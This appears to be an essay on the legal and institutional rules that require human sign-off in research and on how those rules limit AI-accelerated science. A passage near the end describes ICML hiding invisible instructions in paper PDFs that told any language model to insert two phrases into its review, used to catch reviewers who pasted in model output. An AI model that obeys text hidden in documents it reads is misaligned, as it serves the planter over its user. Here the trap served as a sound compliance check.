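# Institutional and legal requirements for human sign-off in research

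## What human sign-off is and how it can slow research

Human sign-off is any step in research that a rule requires a person to perform, approve or take responsibility for. The rule may come from a legislature, a government agency, a funder or a journal. Examples include an ethics board's approval of a study on people and the list of authors on a paper. Most of these rules are older than modern AI, and few mention machines. They require a name, a signature, a set of qualifications or a vote, which until recently only people could supply. AI can now do much of the work that people sign off on, which raises the question of how much the remaining human steps slow research.

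### One drug, from idea to publication

Suppose a university group in the United States thinks that blocking a certain protein would slow a lung disease. To fund the project, the funder will want a principal investigator, a named person who leads the project and answers for it. The next stage is long but involves little sign-off. The group searches the literature, designs molecules and tests them on cells, and the rules let machines do most of this work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a company that used AI to get from discovery to a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months, which usually takes at least five or six years. To patent its molecule, the group must name human inventors.

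Most of the required signatures come when the drug is about to be tested in people. The company or institution that takes responsibility for the trial, called the sponsor, must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the sponsor or its representative must sign the application, which names the people who will monitor the trial and review the safety data. It also identifies the people who reviewed the animal results and concluded that the drug was reasonably safe to try, and gives their qualifications. If the signer has no home or place of business in the United States, someone who does must countersign, presumably so that the FDA has a contact in the country.

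The sponsor must then wait for the IND to take effect, which happens 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency clears it earlier or imposes a clinical hold, an order that stops the trial. No official has to approve the IND. The FDA (2026) is evaluating ways to start first trials in people sooner through its Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program. Unlike the FDA, the ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must explicitly approve the trial before it starts, and it keeps the trial under review afterwards.

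At each hospital, an investigator who is legally responsible for the trial there signs a statement promising to conduct or supervise the work personally and confirming that they have read and understood the document describing the drug's risks. Licensed doctors prescribe and treat. If the team later wants to raise the dose or drop a control group, the sponsor must submit the change to the FDA and get the ethics board's approval again, though the team may act at once to remove an immediate hazard to patients. When the results are in, FDA review teams decide whether to approve the drug, which is the last pre-market step in the FDA's outline *The Drug Development Process*. The paper needs authors who accept responsibility for it, and usually peer reviewers and an editor as well. In all, a particular person has to approve or answer for something at more than a dozen points in the project, most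 of them after the laboratory work.

### Rule, capability and nature

People also do many other steps in this project that no rule reserves for them. A chemist, for example, may choose among the candidate molecules because she is better at it than the software. One way to tell whether a person does a step because of a rule or because of capability is to ask whether a person would still be required if a machine could do it perfectly.

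Capability limits change as the technology does, without anyone having to repeal a rule. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives several examples. Human experts with tacit laboratory knowledge can, for now, narrow down the experiments that AI systems propose. Software that matches patients to trials may cut the hours that staff spend reading medical charts. In mathematics, formal languages such as Lean let a computer check every step of a proof, which has already made validation far less work.

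Other delays come from nature. One of the eight senior biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed pointed to a study that measured an effect three months after the treatment. Such a study takes at least three months, whoever or whatever runs it. Natural delays can be hard to separate from those caused by rules, since a regulator may ask for a longer follow-up than the biology needs. The extra months then come from a rule about evidence, which no sign-off would satisfy.

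These categories are easy to confuse. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe what research would look like with AI at its maximum capability, and people remain in nearly every part of it. They check hypotheses, review interpretations, and give the "final sign-off" on ethics approval. But a laboratory has a person make the final check on a hypothesis out of caution and could choose to stop, whereas it can't choose to skip the ethics board.

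The researchers in the survey had more doubts about speeding up experiment design than about speeding up approvals. All seven who answered the question judged a hundredfold speed-up of experiment design too optimistic, while four of seven found the same figure plausible for ethics approval and permits. All eight also rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration. The sample is tiny, and views from 2025 about what AI can't do have aged quickly. If AI's capability limits disappear and the rules stay the same, the rules will account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

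### What a signature is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why lawmakers put a person into an automated process, from correcting errors to protecting the dignity of those affected. They complain that lawmakers rarely say which reason they have in mind. In research, most sign-off serves one or more of three functions: it names someone who can be blamed, obtains an independent judgment, or restricts a task to qualified people.

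The need to hold someone responsible explains why the sponsor signs, and it explains much of authorship. Under the IND regulations, a sponsor may transfer its duties in writing to a contract research organization, a firm that runs trials for hire. The firm then faces the same regulatory action as the sponsor would. Responsibility can therefore be transferred only to somebody the FDA can act against, and an AI system has no license or money to lose.

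Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly be blamed for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Without those, the person is what the researchers M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who bears the consequences of other people's design choices. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid "scapegoating" that person. A scientist can sign for far more AI-produced work than she could understand. A rule that only requires a name takes seconds to satisfy, and it slows research to the extent that it makes the signer careful.

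Ethics boards and peer reviewers are there for their judgment, and its value depends on whether they have no stake in the project and actually examine it. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside research, an automated system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of the system's accusations were wrong. Human review helped a great deal, but 44% of the accusations in reviewed cases were still wrong.

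If the only purpose of a sign-off rule is to ensure that someone exercises judgment, a good enough machine could provide it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) objects that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. This is a serious objection to having a model review its own output, but a weaker one when the checking system differs enough from the one it checks. Human reviewers from the same field also share blind spots.

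The third function appears in the requirement that sponsors pick only investigators "qualified by training and experience". The FDA can put a trial on hold if the named investigators are not qualified. Lovén (2026) observes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that society still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, even as AI produces more of the diagnosis or the design. License-holders stay scarce however good the software gets. Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a role that exists to preserve a human job, which is one motive behind such rules. A license may protect both patients and incomes, and it is hard to tell from the text of a rule how much it does of each.

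One signature often serves several functions. The investigator who signs for a trial is held responsible for it, must understand its risks, and must hold the right qualifications. An AI system that matched the investigator's judgment would meet only the requirement to understand the risks, so better AI would not by itself remove the need for a human signature.

### Waiting time and checking time

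A convenient way to measure what AI adds to research is to count effective researchers, meaning the number of human researchers who would produce the same output as a given mix of people and AI. If ten people with AI get as much done as forty would without it, they count as forty effective researchers. Sign-off can hold that number down in two distinct ways, by delaying work and by using up labor.

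Waiting time is the calendar time until a project receives a required approval. Checking time is the hours of human work that go into one sign-off. In peer review, waiting time is much longer than checking time, even with several reviewers and a second round. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which the process took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours per review in each round.

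While a protocol is under review by the ethics board, a laboratory can analyze its last study and plan the next one. With enough projects under way, a steady wait delays every result but leaves the number of results per year about the same. The wait does more damage when one step depends on the answer to the step before. A team that needs the first trial to set the dose for the second cannot run them at the same time, so the waits add up. The faster AI does the work in between, the larger the share of the schedule spent waiting. Some of the delay may also be deliberate. Crootof and colleagues include "friction" among their nine reasons for having a human in the process, since lawmakers sometimes want one because humans are slow and slowness can prevent harm.

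The time needed to check each project limits how many a fixed group of people can approve. If AI lets laboratories write five times as many protocols, a board with the same members and hours can still review only as many as before. Running projects in parallel doesn't help, because every project needs the same people's time. Catalini and colleagues base a theory of the economy on this limit, arguing that "human verification bandwidth" becomes the binding constraint on growth once machine work is cheap. They worry that firms will skip the checks and deploy unverified work. A sign-off rule removes that option for anyone who obeys it, which turns an economic pressure into a hard limit.

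Institutions can raise the limit that sign-off places on the pace of research by appointing more people, exempting low-risk work, or letting AI prepare the file so that each decision takes less time. The last option is the cheapest and the easiest to abuse. Crootof and colleagues review research that finds human overseers rubber-stamp decisions and defer too much to machines. A signature given after one minute may look the same on the form as one given after a day, so a low checking time can mean either that the process is efficient or that the reviewer barely checked the work.

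Time spent checking work also adds to the time researchers spend waiting. When submissions arrive faster than reviewers can check them, a queue forms. Lovén sees peer review heading this way, with AI-assisted writing increasing the number of papers faster than reviewers can handle them. A laboratory can then no longer make up for the wait by starting more projects, since each new submission lengthens the queue for everyone.

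### Who can change the rules

How firmly a sign-off binds depends on where the rule comes from. For the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes how Congress and the federal agencies make and unmake the official ones. In descending order of legal force, the sources are:

1. Statutes. Congress passes the federal ones, and state legislatures pass most of those on professional licenses. Only the legislature can amend them, and an agency cannot waive what they demand.
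2. Regulations. An agency writes them under powers that a statute grants, and they bind as a statute does. The IND rules belong here, and so does the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people. To change one, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), responds to them and publishes a final version, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. The White House reviews significant changes before publication. Congress can overturn a regulation, and a court can strike down one that exceeds the agency's powers.
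3. Official guidance. The agency can rewrite this without the comment procedure. The FDA's *Guidances* page calls such documents recommendations that in general do not bind the agency or the public. A company may take another route if it still meets the statutes and regulations.
4. Funders' terms. These bind whoever accepts the money. A private foundation can alter its own terms. A federal agency can too, within its statutes, and grants are exempt from the comment procedure.
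5. Private policy. Journals, publishers and universities set their own rules. Many medical journals follow the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which the committee can revise by its own decision.

This order does not predict how quickly any of these requirements will change or how much they affect a working scientist. A biologist can spend her whole career without dealing with the FDA, but she cannot avoid journals. Changing a lower requirement also leaves the higher ones in place. Even if a university lets software screen every application to its ethics board, a drug trial there would still need the board's approval, because a federal regulation requires it.

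## Authors and inventors must be people

Nearly all journals require a paper's authors to be human, and nearly all countries require the same of a patent's inventors. The authorship rule is mostly private policy, while the inventorship rule comes from statute. The inventorship rule limits who can own the result of research, but not how anyone does the research.

### The four criteria for authorship

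ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* gives four criteria, written for medical journals. An author must meet all of them:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data.
2. Drafting the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version that the journal will publish.
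4. Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

AI systems can already do much of the work in the first two criteria, from designing a study to writing it up. Whether they can meet the third, approving the paper for publication, is less clear. A program can output the word "approved", but Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that this approval would be meaningless, because only an agent that makes informed choices from its own values can consent to publication.

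The ICMJE bans chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position. It adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and license agreements (COPE, 2023). These reasons don't concern the quality of the research, so they would exclude even a system that never made an error.

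People can fail the criteria too. Someone who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or edited the language belongs in the acknowledgments. A scientist might hand a problem to a team of AI agents, come back two weeks later and approve the paper they have written. She can meet the second criterion by reading the draft critically and the last two by signing. But she may not have contributed substantially to the research itself, in which case the paper has no eligible author.

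Resnik and colleagues discuss this "no eligible authors" problem and reject solving it by naming the machine as an author. They would instead have people contribute more from the beginning. If it is too late for that, a person could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment. Some of that work would improve the paper, but some would be done only to give the paper an author, so the rule would create unnecessary work beyond signing.

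I doubt many papers will fall into this gap in practice.

A scientist who thought of the question can claim a part in the study's conception, and one who worked out what the results mean can claim the interpretation. The ICMJE does not define "substantial", and it leaves the authors, not the editors, to decide who qualifies.

### What AI may do if a person signs

In January 2026 the committee added a Section V on AI in publishing to its guidance, alongside changes on data access and scientific misconduct (ICMJE, 2026). The opening of that section, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, calls the use of AI ubiquitous and sets no limit on how much of the work it may do. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* gives the detailed rules. Journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI, and authors should describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper.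 Authors should check the output for errors, bias and plagiarism, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use can require a correction and may count as misconduct.

Under these recommendations, AI may search the literature, propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyze the data, draw the figures and write the text. But at least one person must have contributed substantially, approved the result and agreed to take responsibility for all of it, including the parts that AI wrote.

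Some journals have more permissive AI policies than others. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, assume that many if not most of their authors use AI, in tasks from experimental design to figures, and say there should be no "penalty" for it. Every paper in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal must now carry a disclosure statement. In their own statement, they report that one of them ran Google searches, which come with AI overviews, on October 2. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, prohibits AI for some types of content, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), and holds authors responsible for accuracy whether a person or a machine produced the text.

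PLOS, a nonprofit publisher, has gone further on whose ideas a paper may contain. In May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* required authors to ensure that every hypothesis, interpretation and conclusion represented their "own ideas". Read literally, this requirement excludes a hypothesis that came from a model, however carefully a person tested it. If a scientist can make an idea her own by examining and adopting it, the requirement adds little to the ICMJE's rules.

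On December 2, 2026, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) presented the publisher's latest updates on AI use and disclosure. Manusights' *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from a company that sells manuscript checks, describes PLOS's newer wording, under which AI still cannot be an author. Authors need not disclose AI help with spelling, grammar or clarity, but they must disclose AI that generates or revises content, name the tool and explain how they checked its output. Manusights estimates that drafting a disclosure takes 30 to 60 minutes, far less time than checking the research.

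The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has a different reason for caution. It describes its policy as precautionary and expects to revise it as AI and opinion change (BJPS 2026). But it also describes philosophy as conducted "by persons, for persons", with the aim of understanding rather than just true statements. Better AI would not weaken that reason. That reason seems unlikely to apply to a drug trial, though, where patients mostly care whether the drug works.

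### The argument from moral responsibility

Resnik and colleagues give the fullest recent defense of the ban. They have in mind AI research agents, systems that can plan and carry out research tasks without direct supervision. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An author must be able to take moral responsibility for the work.
2. To be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, be a moral agent and have had a duty concerning it.
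3. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to act on them.
4. Current AI research agents have neither that understanding nor that motivation.
5. Therefore they cannot be authors.

They illustrate the second premise with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but we blame the parent, who had a duty to supervise and can understand that duty. Like the child, an AI agent that fabricates a data point has caused the damage but is not to blame.

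The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Resnik and colleagues say there is too little evidence that today's systems have the properties moral agency requires, including a body, consciousness, self-awareness and emotions such as guilt. They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers require less. It is not obvious why being accountable for a data set should require a body. Resnik and colleagues also accept that future systems might qualify, but think we should treat AI according to what it is now, just as we don't let eight-year-olds vote even though they will one day be adults.

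The ban on AI authorship could survive even if machines had a conscience, because an editor who finds a fabricated image needs someone to hold to account, and a machine would still have nothing to lose. COPE's legal argument therefore seems stronger than the moral one, since it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

The second premise is also a problem for the human author. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists causal control over an outcome among the conditions for responsibility. A scientist whose agents worked alone for two weeks had little control over a step that went wrong. If the conditions for blame are strict enough, they may excuse her as well as the machine.

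Resnik and colleagues find it morally indefensible for nobody to be responsible, so they conclude that the person using the system must be. They note that US regulations allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, without intent, and they consider it reckless to use AI to do research without reviewing its output. They concede that such a case would be unprecedented and would need clearer guidance on the line between negligence and recklessness. The ICMJE's fourth criterion offers a simpler basis for blame because the author has agreed to be accountable, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money whether or not she controlled the friend's spending.

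### Companies, credit and co-authors

If agreement is enough, a company could agree instead of a scientist. Resnik and colleagues consider a bolder version of this idea, in which the law comes to treat AI systems as persons, as it does corporations. They reply that legal status wouldn't settle the ethical question and that the law may change slowly. Neither reply addresses the modest version, in which the AI remains a tool and the firm that runs it accepts liability for the papers the AI produces.

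Drug companies already carry this kind of responsibility as sponsors of trials. A firm could keep complete logs, answer queries for years and pay for a reanalysis, which is more than many departing postdocs can do. But a firm may have less incentive to prevent retractions. One retraction can badly damage a scientist with twenty papers, while a vendor whose system wrote twenty thousand might treat retractions as a routine business expense. The ICMJE lets a group put its collective name on a paper but still asks that the individuals who take responsibility be identified. Corporate liability looks useful as an addition to a human author, but less convincing as a replacement.

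Another proposal would separate credit from accountability, so that a paper could list an AI system as an author while people remained accountable for the paper. Its supporters argue that nobody can reliably tell human text from AI text. Resnik and colleagues reply that editors could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, and ghostwriting was still wrong. This is a fair reply about enforcement, but the case for separating credit from accountability doesn't depend on enforcement.

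Journals already separate credit from responsibility to a large extent. Acknowledgments, contribution statements and AI disclosures all record work by people or tools that aren't responsible for the paper. The other benefits of authorship, such as promotion and grants, are of no use to an AI system. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a tracking number so that others can trace a recurring error across papers, which would help readers more than a name on the byline.

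The harder problem is that the human can receive undeserved credit. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* that when AI supplies the core intellectual contribution, the person who signs becomes "a proxy for the machine". Disclosing the AI's contribution reduces this problem only if hiring and grant committees read the disclosure.

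*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) disputes the first premise of the moral argument with evidence from current practice. Many co-authors of large medical studies cannot answer for the whole paper. A statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor at one trial site may be unable to judge the analysis. In some collaborations nobody, including the lead author, grasps both the overall argument and how each part supports it. If authorship requires answering for the whole paper, Levy argues, many papers have far fewer authors than they list, and some have none.

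Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop accountability as a criterion for authorship, in which case AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce it strictly and move many human authors into a lesser category. Or they could make each author accountable only for their own contribution. This would fit current practice best and would still exclude AI, since Levy agrees that it cannot take responsibility even for its own part.

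His argument persuasively counters the claim that every author vouches for the whole paper. Its support for AI authorship is much weaker, because the least disruptive of his options keeps the ban on it. Mirończuk (2026) develops that option in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, arguing that contributors must be able to understand, justify and defend the claims within their own contribution, including claims that an AI output shaped. They need not be able to produce the output from scratch. Depending on the task, they might check sources, run tests or compare alternatives. Using a model to format references or collect candidate papers is routine, but letting it decide which sources or interpretations count requires real evaluation.

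Meeting this standard would take far more time than signing a paper. If properly checking an AI-written paper takes a scientist one working week, she can answer for about 45 papers a year. If ten minutes is enough, she can sign for more than 10,000. The ICMJE's criteria do not specify a number of hours. Resnik and colleagues want researchers to supervise an agent as they would a graduate student, with critical feedback throughout, and accept that this will reduce efficiency somewhat.

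### How much a signature catches

Evidence from computer science suggests that authors don't always check even simple things. Salatino and colleagues report that more than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, contained references that AI had invented. The conference accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, so the known cases amount to roughly 1%. The cases drew criticism, but Salatino and colleagues found no tangible consequences for the authors.

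That is a low rate, but invented references are among the easiest errors to find. Anyone can look up a title in a minute, whereas a flaw in the analysis may take days to uncover. Having several human authors, each with a reputation to protect, was not enough to get every reference checked in these cases. This doesn't show that the same people neglected the science, because authors probably read their bibliographies less carefully than their results. The lack of consequences makes it less likely that future authors will be more careful.

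Disclosure works less well. Mirończuk cites a 2026 analysis by He and Bu, who found that about 70% of the journals they studied had AI policies, but only about 0.1% of the full texts examined since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, still far below the rate of AI use that statistical signs suggest.

Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that some fear biased treatment from editors. A 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway, which Mirończuk also describes, gives that fear some support. They asked 402 Americans, none recruited as experts, to judge researchers who delegated work either to a language model or to a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable and expected it to produce less accurate results.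 Editors may well judge differently, but an author who is unsure how they will react has little to gain by disclosing.

### Publishing without a journal

A scientist can avoid journal reviewers by posting a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, but usually cannot avoid the authorship rule. arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, also tells authors not to list AI tools as authors and holds the people who sign a paper responsible for its contents. Newcomers may need an endorsement from an established author. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, because AI had made such papers quick to write. This requirement did not apply to ordinary research papers.

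Other venues have dropped the requirement that authors be human. Salatino and colleagues mention aiXiv, a preprint server open to work by both people and AI, and the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (Agents4Science), which a group at Stanford held in October 2025. Its organizers required AI systems to be the primary authors and had AI review the papers. People could still be co-authors, so Salatino and colleagues overstate the change when they say the conference replaced humans completely. Agents4Science showed that organizers can drop the ban on AI authors for their own event without anyone's permission. However, a paper there may count for little when a university hires, which gives established journals much of their influence over scientists.

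Companies depend less on journals. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI directly published a computer-checked, AI-produced proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a committee of five outside experts then examined and accepted the proof.

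A formal proof greatly reduces the need for an author to vouch for correctness, though people must still judge whether its definitions match the theory they are meant to describe. But the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Jackson and colleagues recount a similar dispute over OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician alleged that the company may have exploited his group's work, which OpenAI denies. Verifying a proof with software does not show whose ideas it used, and under the ICMJE's rules human authors are responsible for attribution.

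Few groups could copy this route. Five leading experts will read a proof of that importance from almost anyone, but a biologist with a modest result needs a journal to find even two reviewers. Most laboratory findings also lack a formal proof, so readers must rely more on the people who report them.

### Inventors and the test of conception

An author can adopt work that a machine did by examining it and promising to answer for it. US patent law is stricter because an inventor must have conceived the invention. Courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Building or testing the invention afterwards, or paying for it, doesn't make someone an inventor. Resnik and colleagues note that corporations have had legal rights in the United States for over 130 years and still cannot be inventors, though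 they can own patents that human inventors transfer to them.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed two US patent applications naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor, and the Patent and Trademark Office refused them. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases upheld the refusal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The court expressly left open how the law treats inventions a person makes with AI's help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

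Courts elsewhere have mostly agreed. The UK Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the substantive requirements.

Under guidance issued in February 2024, the US patent office judged inventions made with AI by whether a person had contributed significantly, applying a test that courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database. It applies the ordinary test of conception whether or not anyone used AI, and uses the joint-inventor test only when more than one person is involved. Examiners reject applications that name an AI system as an inventor.

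If a chemist in the group that wants to block a protein in the lungs designs a molecule and uses software to predict how well it binds, she has conceived the molecule. If she only asks a model for a molecule that blocks the protein, and it returns a structure with instructions for making it, her claim to be the inventor is much weaker. Courts have long held that wanting a result is different from conceiving the means to achieve it. She could argue that she formed the complete idea when she read and understood the output, much as a scientist may conceive an invention on seeing an experiment succeed. The office's guidance makes that argument more plausible by treating AI as laboratory equipment, but it does not bind the courts.

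If no person conceived any part of an invention, nobody can validly patent it in the United States. The AI's owner doesn't become the inventor by default, and naming an employee who conceived nothing makes the patent vulnerable in court. Inventors also sign a declaration that they believe they are the original inventors, and a willfully false declaration can bring a fine or up to five years in prison. The patent office generally presumes that the named inventors are the true ones, so a wrongly named inventor would more likely be discovered years later, when a competitor challenges the patent and asks for the records of what the AI produced.

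Such an invention can still be useful and profitable. A firm can keep it secret if customers can't work it out from the product. It may be able to patent a later improvement that a person conceived, such as a new formulation. The FDA also gives a new drug a period of protection that doesn't depend on patents, generally five years for a conventional drug and twelve for a biological one. This is often shorter than the protection a patent would give, so a company has reason to keep a chemist involved in the design and record what she contributed, even when the software could finish the design without her.

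## Peer reviewers and grant applicants

Journals and funders rely on a limited number of people who are qualified and willing to review new research. AI has made papers and grant applications much quicker to write, so these reviewers have more to read. Most journals and funders nonetheless restrict reviewers' use of AI. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, also limits how many applications a principal investigator can submit in a year.

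### What reviewers may do with AI

The rules for reviewers range from a ban to permission with conditions:

- The ICMJE leaves the decision to each journal. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, a reviewer must follow the journal's policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose the use and check the output.
- Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, tells reviewers not to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, according to the careers site Academic Jobs.
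- NIH has the strictest rule of the four. Since June 2023 its reviewers may not use generative AI to analyze an application or to write a critique of it, as NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) explains. Reviewers sign an agreement to that effect, though NIH may make exceptions for accessibility technology. NIH (2026) restated the ban in May.
- The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran two policies side by side in 2026. Policy A banned language models from reviewing altogether, while Policy B let reviewers use them for some tasks. Authors could insist on Policy A for their paper.

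Under ICML's Policy B, a reviewer may use a model to help her understand a paper but not to judge it. She may ask it to explain the mathematics, find related work or polish a finished review, but not to summarize the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. ICML expects her to read the whole main text herself and holds her responsible for every word she submits.

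Bans on AI in peer review are common outside computer science. In a study of 100 leading medical journals, reported by the managed care journal AJMC, 46 journals prohibited it and 32 allowed limited use. Of the journals with guidance on AI, 91% prohibited uploading manuscript content. Many of the more permissive journals must therefore have allowed reviewers to use AI only on their own writing.

Journals and funders most often give confidentiality as their reason. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* describes a submitted manuscript as the authors' private property, and premature disclosure could harm them. NIH argued in 2023 that nobody could guarantee where AI tools send or store users' data. This is a good reason to keep applications out of a public chatbot, but a poor reason to ban a model that the funder runs on its own computers or one whose provider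 has agreed not to keep the data. Policy B already accepts tools that don't train on users' data and limit how long they keep it. Authors can also waive their own confidentiality.

Some funders have started to make exceptions. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain does not prohibit uploading, according to Salatino and colleagues. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, plans to try secure language models for organizing and summarizing submissions in one program, according to *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal*, a post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software.

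Accountability and quality are the other common reasons. ICML holds reviewers responsible for their reviews whatever tools they used, much as journals do with authors. The publisher John Benjamins prohibits AI-generated reports because it doesn't think AI has the expertise it invites reviewers for. AI's capabilities may change, so the publisher will have to keep checking whether this is still true. ICML also lists keeping human assessment as an aim in itself, which would still apply if models improved.

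### How well reviewers follow the rules

Many reviewers use AI anyway. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at several AI conferences. Salatino and colleagues cite a later analysis, which found that AI may have generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, so not every AI-written review broke its rules.

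Pangram, which makes AI-text detection software, supplied the ICLR data. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that, in AI-written reviews, fully human-written papers received scores about a point higher on average than fully AI-generated ones. This is some evidence against the concern that models favor AI-generated prose, although the AI-generated papers may have been worse.

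*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tested compliance more directly. For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a model and pasted in the output. A person then checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. The organizers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

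They acted only against reviewers under Policy A, who had all either chosen it or said they would accept it. They found 795 violations by 506 people and removed the reviews involved. They also dismissed 51 reviewers who had used AI for more than half of their reviews.

ICML requires authors to nominate a reviewer with each submission, which let the organizers impose a serious penalty. They rejected the 497 papers tied to the 398 nominated reviewers who broke the rules, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections applied to co-authors too, even if they had followed every rule. Authors whose NeurIPS papers contained invented references had faced no such consequences.

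The violations came to about 1% of all reviews, but this understates how often reviewers broke the rule, because the total includes reviews under Policy B. The rate among Policy A reviews must have been higher. The trap was also easy to avoid and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. A reviewer who rewrote the model's output, or asked it about one paragraph at a time, would probably have gone undetected. ICML showed that it could catch and punish careless violations, but not that it could keep AI out of reviewing.

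### The AAAI-26 trial

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried using AI openly in peer review. Its 2026 conference received more than 30,000 submissions, twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to at least two from people. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. AAAI promised to keep the papers confidential and not to use them to train language models.

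The system assessed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and reviewers and received 5,834 responses, each rating one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

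These ratings should be discounted somewhat, because people chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also liked the AI reviews more than reviewers did, perhaps partly because a review without a score cannot get a paper rejected.

The answers from reviewers and senior committee members are more relevant to whether AI could replace a person. In this group, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would likely have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

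In a separate test that supported the same conclusion, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers. The system identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. The system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The researchers did not give human reviewers the same test, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. The trial used models from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed these gaps.

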